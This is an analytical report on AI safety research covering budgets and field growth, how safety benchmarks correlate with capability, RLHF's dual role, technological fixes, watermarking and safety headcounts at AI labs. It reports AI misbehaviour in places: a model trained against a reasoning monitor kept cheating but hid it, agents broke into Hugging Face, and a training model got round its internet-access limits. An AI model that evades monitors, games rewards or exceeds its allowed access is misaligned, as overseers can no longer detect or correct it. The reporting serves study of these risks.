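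Redwood itself thinks the effect is weaker in practice, because discoveries spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If the rival gets the same discovery within weeks, most of the extra three months disappear. Earlier models of races give mixed results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources could raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms were competing.

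The argument also depends on why the developer takes precautions. An employee who understands the risks and threatens to resign can ask for whatever adds the most safety for the least burden on the developer. A regulator or a worried public may instead demand something that is easy to explain or verify. The developer will then look for the easiest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Redwood concludes that the idea of a general safety budget does not hold in such cases, and that researchers may do better to press for particular measures. It expects both situations to arise during the development of dangerous AI.

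A developer may spend more on safety research as it grows but leave safety's share of its research unchanged, for example by doubling both its safety and its capabilities research. Whether that makes people safer depends on how quickly safety problems get harder as systems get more powerful.

### How fast the field could grow

Safety research can't absorb unlimited money, because too few people have been trained to do it. Newcomers need experienced colleagues to teach them which problems matter and to find the flaws in their results. If funders increase their grants faster than the field can train people, they may just bid up salaries or pay for weaker projects. They may also end up funding capabilities research under a new name. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary work as safety research when they apply for grants.

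This limits how fast the field can grow more than how large it can become. A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers in which every two trained one newcomer a year would grow by 50 percent a year and be ten times as large in under six years. Developers could also retrain some of the engineers they already employ, and researchers who are waiting for compute could use more of it without new colleagues.

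A shortage of people is therefore a fair objection to moving a third of every AI research budget into safety next year. It is also a reason to start increasing safety funding steadily soon, since students and engineers are more likely to enter the field if they expect to find jobs there.

### Doubts about the danger

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, considers fears of an existential catastrophe exaggerated, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). If he is right, the case for enormous safety budgets fails. In Jones's calculation, the best budget falls to zero when the risk is small enough. Developers would still need research on accidents and misuse, but more of their motivation for it could come from customers and courts.

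Some sceptics suspect that developers have commercial reasons for talking about danger. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has argued that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to protect their lead and write the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest too. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls for slower development had come at a suspicious time, just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. But she also thinks the companies are genuinely worried.

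These suspicions are a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but they are weak evidence about the danger itself, because a company can profit from a true warning. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can lose control of its systems for a time, though not that AI could end humanity. The two sides disagree about whether such failures will stay small as systems become more powerful.

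Other critics agree that there is a shortfall but think the neglected research is on harms already happening. They see little reason to trust a company with a hypothetical superhuman system if it can't stop its present products from hurting people. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, objected to its reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay described in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she wrote that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and their relationships. A business that relied on their attention would have reason to influence them and make them more dependent. This is also a problem for Daniela Amodei's argument, because here the market would reward the harm.

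Even the tests for present harms can be poor. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report only one test of social bias, accuracy on a question set called BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other tests of bias.

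People who worry about present harms disagree with Bengio and Hinton about how to divide safety research, but they have no reason to think the total is large enough. Developers face some pressure to respond to present harms because a chatbot's victims can complain and sue, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### How alignment research became a product

People on both sides tend to assume that research is either for safety or for capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was both.

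In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They trained a system to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having people compare short clips of its behaviour, without giving it access to the formula that would normally have rewarded it. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did, and could teach it a complex new behaviour in about an hour. The researchers presented this mainly as a way to reduce the work of human oversight enough to make it practical for the most advanced systems.

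OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model that had learned to predict text but was not very good at doing what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the resulting InstructGPT models, which had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in their training on human data. Raters found their answers more appropriate, and the models followed explicit instructions more reliably. Alignment researchers and paying customers both want a model to do what its user intends. OpenAI used the same general method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

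A spillover is a contribution that safety research makes to capabilities, or the reverse. The size of the spillover from RLHF is disputed. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, but warned against assuming that every improvement to it was progress on alignment. A commenter on the post guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter thought human feedback deserved most of the credit.

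Another comment argued that the group that built ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have found this method or one just as good. If so, the alignment researchers helped the products arrive a little sooner but did not make them possible. The $10 billion figure is one reader's guess, and nobody can test what would have happened without the original 2017 paper.

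### Which safety tests follow capability

Besides the two tests of human preferences, Ren and colleagues compared many other kinds of safety test with their capabilities score. They calculated this score by putting the capability test results on a common scale and finding the single weighted combination that varied most across the chat models. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

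They adjusted the safety tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent means that a safety test and the capabilities score put the models in the same order, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other. These are some of the results:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
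| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts people have written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
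| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the safety tests correlated closely with capability. More capable models generally had a better grasp of what is right or true, but they often did not behave better. They were more likely to flatter their users, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

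Whether calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model is right half the time and always has 50 percent confidence, while another is right 95 percent of the time and always has 95 percent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on a yes-or-no question the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The second therefore looks much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate.

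A safety property such as truthfulness can be important even if it is closely correlated with capability, but if it improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. A correlation across models also doesn't show that capability caused the improvement, because the companies that train the best models may also do the most safety training. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing one model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues agree that this helps, but doubt that researchers will stick to this practice once a test becomes popular.

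Later studies of newer models also found that the link varies. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten frontier models in ten languages, and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general test in the same language (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages.

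Wang and colleagues examined tests for agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks with tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The models' ability to sort safe from unsafe records correlated strongly with their general knowledge (0.71), but their ability to recognise the safe ones hardly correlated with it (0.16). A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

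The agent tests also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model could score well by refusing to help or by lacking the skill to finish.

The much larger comparison by Desai and colleagues supports part of the 2024 result. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were not closely related to capability. But safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, and a shared question format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did. The pattern held for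 models released before and after October 2024. Some safety scores therefore seem to mostly reflect general ability, but the figure of around half is specific to the tests and models that Ren and colleagues chose.

### What the overlap does to a safety share

Suppose two developers each employ 1,000 researchers. The first puts 300 of them in an alignment department, but 200 of those work on making answers more pleasant and useful to customers. The second has a safety team of 50. Another 400 of its researchers spend a quarter of their time training models to refuse dangerous requests and catching misuse, which adds the equivalent of 100 full-time people.

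The first developer would report a safety share of 30 percent of its research staff, and the second 5 percent. Counting by the work itself would give 10 and 15 percent. An outsider who compared the reported shares would conclude that the first developer did six times as much safety research as the second, when it did a third less.

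## Whether technology should be used to repair technology's harms

The objection to using technology to repair technology's harms would still apply even if safety research received a much larger share of resources. People were arguing over technological fixes decades before chatbots existed, and discussions of the subject usually start with an essay by a nuclear physicist who favored such fixes.

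### Weinberg and the quick fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg asked how far engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. A social problem exists, he wrote, because many people behave in ways that society can't accept, so solving it means persuading each of them to change. Solving a technical problem, he argued, takes far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

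Weinberg thought a device could either remove a social problem without changing people's attitudes or alter the problem so that it was easier to solve. He thought mass production had eased poverty by making so many goods that even an unfair distribution left enough to go round, and that the hydrogen bomb had similarly helped prevent war by giving leaders a selfish reason to avoid it. A woman has to choose an intrauterine device only once, whereas taking the contraceptive pill requires her to stay motivated every day.

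Weinberg's most detailed example was water. Changing behaviour would mean asking Californians to water their lawns less, or asking people to stay in the Midwest, where water is plentiful. Weinberg proposed to let Californians keep their lawns and to desalinate seawater with nuclear power. He had little doubt that huge plants of this kind would appear on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He also praised the campaigner Ralph Nader for observing that a safer car would probably reduce deaths faster than lessons in careful driving.

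One of Weinberg's examples was to give every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, an air conditioner and free electricity, on the theory that race riots follow hot weather. He called this idea "really fanciful", but it fits his definition. It also shows what worries critics, because the air conditioners might prevent a riot without changing anything that people in Watts were angry about.

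Weinberg admitted much of this himself. Technological fixes, he wrote, "tend to be incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". (A metastable state lasts only until a large enough shock disturbs it.) His main example was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed. But he proposed to remedy its weaknesses with two more technological fixes, civil defence and cheap nuclear energy. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could give reformers more options and more time.

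Johnston's *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018) reports that Weinberg hinted that engineers might eventually supplant social scientists and perhaps lawmakers. Weinberg also had an institutional reason for his enthusiasm about technological fixes. He pointed out that the government already owned large laboratories full of engineers, and he asked it to put them to work on social problems. An AI developer is in much the same position, because its existing staff can have a new filter running within weeks, but it can't pass a liability law.

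### What a good fix can do

A technological fix can be very valuable because it avoids the need to persuade people to change their behavior. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke asks readers to imagine a pandemic fought only with shutdowns, masks and social distancing, all of which proved divisive. Vaccines also had opponents, but people who accepted them needed only a few appointments rather than years of living differently.

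AI developers can sometimes do even better. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with nerve agents, the refusal applies in every conversation, whereas no campaign could persuade every user never to ask. The developer can also measure the effect of a change by having testers try a thousand ways around the refusal before and after it. These advantages weaken once other people have the model's weights, because they can train the model to stop refusing.

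Technical fixes are also attractive because they can be faster than legislation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country full of geniuses. A technical safeguard may be the only one that can be ready before the harm occurs. Weinberg also argued that such fixes buy time, and both arguments depend on somebody using that time to do the slower work.

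### Protective technology first

Weinberg's fixes mostly addressed problems that already existed. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could also change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. Suppose that cheap tools for designing viruses will be available in ten years, and a vaccine that works against any virus in fifteen. Suppose also that the chance of a disastrous attack is 2 percent in each year between the two, and zero once the vaccine is available. The total risk over the five-year gap is then about 10 percent. Either bringing the vaccine forward or delaying the design tools by three years would cut that to about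 4 percent.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and other funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful, from defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and from substitutes, which provide similar benefits at lower risk. Governments have already supported low-emission energy as a substitute to limit climate change. In AI, alignment would be a safety technology, and a better way of patching software would be a defensive one. A medical model that can't browse the internet or run programs might be a substitute for a general-purpose agent.

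Applying this requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Amodei mentions the standard difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't tell what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Funders can reduce the problem by choosing protections that would be useful in many possible futures, such as clean indoor air, which would help against both natural and engineered diseases.

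Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). In response to people who wanted to speed up all technology, he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, instead. The defences he lists include physical infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and ways to help people judge what is true. He prefers decentralised defences, because a government or company that runs everyone's protection could use it to control them.

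Developers can easily adopt only part of either version. Bostrom and Sandbrink's principle includes slowing dangerous technology, which costs a developer money, whereas speeding up protective technology gives it something to sell. A company that does only the second can still describe its work as defensive. Buterin did not think defensive technology would be enough on its own. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he supported legal liability and suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

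Many technologies also help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in. Amodei writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and treats it as proof that frontier models are now a matter of national security. Whether such a model does more to protect people than to endanger them depends partly on the decision about who gets access first.

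### Technical answers to AI's harms

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did. One answer is a detector, a program that learns from real and fake examples to spot the traces of a fake. In a contest that Facebook ran in 2020, the winning detector was right 83 percent of the time on the public test set but about 65 percent of the time on a hidden set of videos, where guessing would have been right half the time. Both detectors and fakes have improved since. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that were circulating in 2024 and found that they did far worse than on older test sets.

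The developer of an image or text generator can make its output easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a suitable program can recognise. Detectors then don't have to rely on accidental traces, which disappear as generators improve. But the developer has to cooperate, and someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator without a watermark.

Proof of personhood lets people prove that they are human, rather than trying to detect machines. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a system in which a trusted body issues one credential to each person. The holder can then use cryptography to show a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. A spammer with one credential could open only one account on a given site, however many bots they had. People could still sell their credentials or lend them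 to a bot, so the system is better at limiting the number of fake accounts than at guaranteeing that a human is behind each account.

The best-known attempt at this is World, a project that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop temporarily in March 2024. Sam Altman co-founded World and also runs OpenAI, whose products help make it hard to tell people from machines online. His dual role illustrates why critics distrust this kind of remedy, since the same person can profit from both the problem and the solution, but it doesn't show that the Orb is a bad idea.

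Computer security may be the best case for a technical answer. In August 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. A good patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including those who use AI, and does not depend on their cooperation. But it protects only the computers it is installed on, and hospitals and small businesses are often slow to install patches.

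### Fixes that rebound

Weinberg thought fixes might replace one problem with another. The historian Edward Tenner collected dozens of cases in his 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back* and called them revenge effects. A revenge effect undermines the original gain, whereas a side effect is a separate harm, such as hair loss from a drug that cures leukaemia. Burglar alarms made their owners safer but may have promoted crime elsewhere, according to a review published by CAP, a policy research centre in Munich. Kirkus Reviews reports that football helmets encouraged a more violent style of play and led to more serious injuries. Farnam Street gives the example of heavy antibiotic use, which breeds bacteria that are harder to treat.

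Tenner also noticed that technology tends to turn acute problems into chronic ones. According to *Why Things Bite Back*, the London Review of Books' review of his book, rapid evacuation in the late 1970s sharply reduced the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching hospital, but many more people then needed daily care for severe brain damage. Few would call this a reason to stop rapid evacuation, but it created a need for nurses that its funders may not have budgeted for.

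Something similar could happen with chatbots. A developer can train a model not to encourage suicide, which is an urgent and fairly well-defined problem. It is harder to deal with millions of people slowly coming to rely on a chatbot instead of their friends, and more people may do so if the chatbot seems safer.

The London Review of Books' reviewer criticizes Tenner's theory for lacking a general mechanism that covers both pesticides and telephone networks. Pesticides breed resistant insects because a beetle that survives the spray has the crop to itself, but nothing in a telephone network benefits from thwarting its engineers. Whether something counts as a revenge effect can also depend on how one interprets the original purpose. The reviewer adds that Tenner does not believe every solution meets an equal and opposite problem, and that he accepts that technology has eliminated smallpox.

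AI safeguards do seem to resemble the beetle case more than the telephone case. People who want to misuse a model try many prompts and share the ones that work, so each new filter helps to select the attacks that get past it. Training can similarly select for model behaviour that evades a safeguard. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the first model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. Baker and colleagues recommended not applying such pressure to the reasoning, even though a penalty would remove some misbehaviour.

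### Safer cars and faster drivers

Risk compensation is a revenge effect in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), a study of the safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices, but Peltzman's statistics suggested that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. His figures over time indicated that the rules had saved the lives of some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

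The net effect of a safety device depends on how much less carefully people behave because of it. Suppose a device halves the chance that a crash kills the driver, but drivers become less careful and have 20 percent more crashes. Driver deaths still fall by 40 percent, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Pedestrians, whom the device does not protect, die 20 percent more often. Crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit to drivers.

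Later research mostly rejects Peltzman's strong claim that drivers respond to safety devices by taking enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) compared seat belt use and deaths across American states. It found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The weaker claim, that some people take more risks with some devices, has better support. In an experiment with Munich taxis, drivers with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without.

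Tenner himself argues against the strong version in an extract in Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025). He writes that car safety statistics contradict it as a general long-term rule, though it may apply while a device is new.

An AI developer might release a more powerful model because it trusts its new monitor, or a programmer might stop reading the code written by a model that seems reliable. In Gan's model of an AI race, developers did more capabilities research when he gave them more safety research, but the risk still fell. As with the cars, the change in behavior offset only part of the safety benefit, though this result comes from the model's assumptions rather than from observing developers.

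There is also reason to expect more risk compensation from developers than from drivers. A driver who speeds may die in the crash, which encourages some restraint even with good brakes. A developer that hurries mostly endangers other people, most of whom are in the position of Peltzman's pedestrians.

### Solutionism

Tenner and Peltzman ask whether a fix will work. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov instead attacks what he calls solutionism, the habit of treating complicated social situations as neat problems that the right software could solve. A solutionist fix can work perfectly and still be a mistake, because its designer chose the problem to suit the tool.

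One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin with a smartphone in the lid. Each time someone closes the lid, the phone photographs the contents. Strangers online judge how well the household recycles, and the pictures go on Facebook so that friends can compete. This may well increase recycling, but it turns a duty to other people into a game and focuses on what households throw away rather than on how much packaging companies produce.

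Weinberg had noticed the same tendency but did not object to it. He doubted that people would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as a solution, and he thought a good solution helped people focus on a problem. Morozov would say that it can also lead them to neglect other problems.

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues applied this criticism to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They describe five traps for researchers who try to make algorithms fair. One is the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will be arrested again if released. Researchers can adjust the program until it is wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, but this doesn't settle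 whether a court should lock people up based on a prediction. The paper also warns of a ripple effect, in which a new tool changes the institution around it. For example, judges might release fewer people if they feel that the program's prediction protects them from blame.

A team that asks how to make a program fair has already ruled out doing without the program. Similarly, a team that asks how to make a chatbot safe for thirteen-year-olds has ruled out keeping it from them. The team works for the company that makes the chatbot, so it may have no authority to conclude that they shouldn't have it.

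This is a good argument for asking the wider question first, and for having somebody outside the company ask it, but a weaker reason to reject a particular safeguard. Nobody needs a subtle account of the social situation to see that a model shouldn't explain how to spread anthrax. Waiting for deeper reform can also harm people the fix would have helped in the meantime, as it would have if Nader had put off safer cars until Americans learned to drive well. Many successful fixes have needed reform as well. Seat belts, for example, save more lives when the law requires people to wear them.

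### Robinson's charge of repair after the event

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the company's framework for assessing dangerous abilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

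Robinson's evidence included two incidents, which Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* summarises. OpenAI improved its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Later, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, as it should have. So the first repair did not prevent a second, related failure. Two incidents can't show how often repairs fail, and OpenAI would say that the alert itself was an improvement. Robinson also mentioned Anthropic, which had admitted that a faulty configuration had switched off some of its safeguards.

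The obvious defence of trial and error is that nobody can predict every way people will use a new product. A cautious release lets a company find faults while they are small. This works well for a chatbot that is rude to customers, because they complain, the company retrains the model, and little harm is done. It works less well if a fault stays hidden for months or does harm that can't be undone. Robinson cites Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of the early work on human feedback, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano warns that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, which would leave no chance to try again.

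Robinson wants AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add backups so that one broken part or human error doesn't cause a disaster. But as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, those industries learned much of what they know from accidents that killed thousands of people. Aviation became safe partly through trial and error, as investigators and regulators made sure every airline learned from each crash. AI developers could use the investigators' methods without repeating the crashes, but only for faults similar to ones engineers already understand.

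He does not object to technical remedies as such. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he asks for "new science" to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and wants it before companies build systems significantly more capable than today's. His position is close to differential technological development inside a single company, where safeguards are developed before the capabilities they are meant to contain.

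OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company therefore does claim to use remedies other than technology, such as pausing. Amodei goes further in his essay, calling for compulsory tests by outsiders, like those in aviation, and for a government power to block a dangerous model. These proposals count against the claim that the industry offers only technology, although supporting a law is much easier for a company than complying with one.

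### Three rules for when a fix works

In December 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published *Three rules for technological fixes* in *Nature* to help governments tell which social problems research could solve quickly. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, as Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes*, but the work on vaccines has produced far more practical progress.

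ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* lists three rules for technological fixes. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. People must be able to assess its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial standards. Research is most likely to help decisively when it improves an existing standardised technical core.

A vaccine largely prevents a disease by itself, so it succeeds even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call the "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. People can measure its effect by counting measles cases before and after vaccination. Researchers have been improving the same basic device for more than two centuries. The teaching of reading has no comparable technology. A method that works for one teacher may fail for another, because the result also depends on the child, the home and the school. Experts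 disagree about which method is best, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century.

A fix that passes all three rules lets people who disagree about values accept the same solution. In their words, which Pielke quotes, it offers "technical resolution" but no "moral absolution". The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules as a screening step within a longer process of choosing technologies and policies. This seems right, since a fix could pass all three and still be too expensive or do too much harm elsewhere.

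Watermarks for text are a good AI remedy to try the rules on, because the method is simple enough to follow. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a program that uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list before the model picks the next word. (Strictly, the program works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) It then nudges the model towards green. A reader sees nothing odd, but anyone who knows how the program makes the lists can count the green words. If the lists are equally long, ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number, G, exceeds that:

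z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a 200-word answer contains 130 green words. Then z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. If somebody then has another program rewrite the answer, leaving the pattern intact in only a fifth of the text, the expected number of green words falls to 106. Ordinary text contains at least that many about one time in five, so the detector can't distinguish the rewritten answer from ordinary text.

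Watermarking passes the cause-and-effect test only for a narrow problem. It can help a developer recognise its own model's output, for instance to keep it out of the next model's training data. It does much less to prevent deception, because the people who most want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove the watermark or use a model without one. Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it even if the neighbours refuse, a watermark protects the reader only if the forger uses it. It also does nothing for a woman in a fake sexual image, who suffers even if everyone knows the image is fake.

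Watermarking can be judged by clearer standards, because researchers can report how many marked texts a detector catches and how many human texts it wrongly flags. Its social effect is harder to assess. There is no agreed way to count how many voters a watermark kept from being misled, and watermarking could mislead some people if they come to trust anything unmarked.

Watermarking technology is also partly developed. Engineers have been hiding marks in images for decades, and several developers have working systems. But a detector for one company's watermark usually can't read another's, and text is much harder to mark durably than images. There may also be a limit to how much watermarks can improve. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that under plausible assumptions no watermark can survive an attacker who can keep making small changes and checking that the quality hasn't dropped.

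Competition between developers can keep even a narrow technical fix from being used. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark that was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT wrote enough text, but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The fix therefore needs a law that binds every developer, which would remove that disadvantage. The EU's AI Act requires synthetic content to be marked in a form that machines can detect.

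Research on keeping very capable systems under control is more like teaching reading than like vaccination. Researchers have useful methods, such as training on human feedback, but no agreed way of showing that a model will behave well when nobody is monitoring it. Sarewitz and Nelson say that supporters of this kind of work should describe it as basic research, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. They do not say that governments should stop funding it. A developer that accepted this description could still spend heavily on the research, but it would have no grounds for assuming, when it plans its next model, that the results will be ready in time.

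## How much of AI research is safety research

How soon safety research will be ready depends partly on how much of it people are doing, but nobody has measured that for the whole industry. The evidence consists of a staff count at four developers, Anthropic's figures for one week of compute, two classifications of publications, and a few budgets. Each is a fraction of a different total, so they don't estimate the same thing.

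### Counting people

The staff count comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), a column for which Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai to search public profiles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the version in Mint. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, nearly a third.

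Some of those 373 people probably shouldn't be counted as safety researchers, because Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay for reports of flaws. But the search could also miss people who do safety work in other teams, as Anthropic objected. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described its own as extensive, but neither gave a number. xAI did not reply.

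The total of 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, which lowers the safety share. If only half of the 11,000 did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, they would make up 6.8 percent of the research staff. The count is still useful despite these objections, because safety staff could be a third of all employees only if there were about 3,700 of them and Glass.ai had missed nine out of ten.

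An informal tally from September 2025, which updated the one from 2022, put the whole field at about 600 full-time staff in technical safety research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Its compiler looked for organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated the staff of each from its website. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, fast enough to double in under four years.

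That tally listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, Glass.ai found nearly three times as many at Anthropic. The company may have hired some of them in between, but much of the difference probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health. The two figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much Anthropic's safety staff grew.

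### One week of compute

Anthropic released figures for its own compute on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI agents.

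Both percentages are shares of totals that leave out the chips used to answer customers' questions, so neither is a share of all Anthropic's compute. They are also separate figures, not the ends of a range. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That wording overstates the total from which the percentages were calculated. It also suggests that the work was watching models in use, when most of what Anthropic counted seems to have been research.

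If the AI-driven projects are part of the larger total, the two percentages also limit what the rest of the research can look like. Let a be the fraction of research compute that goes to AI-driven projects. The safety share of the remaining research is then

(6 − 12a) / (1 − a) percent

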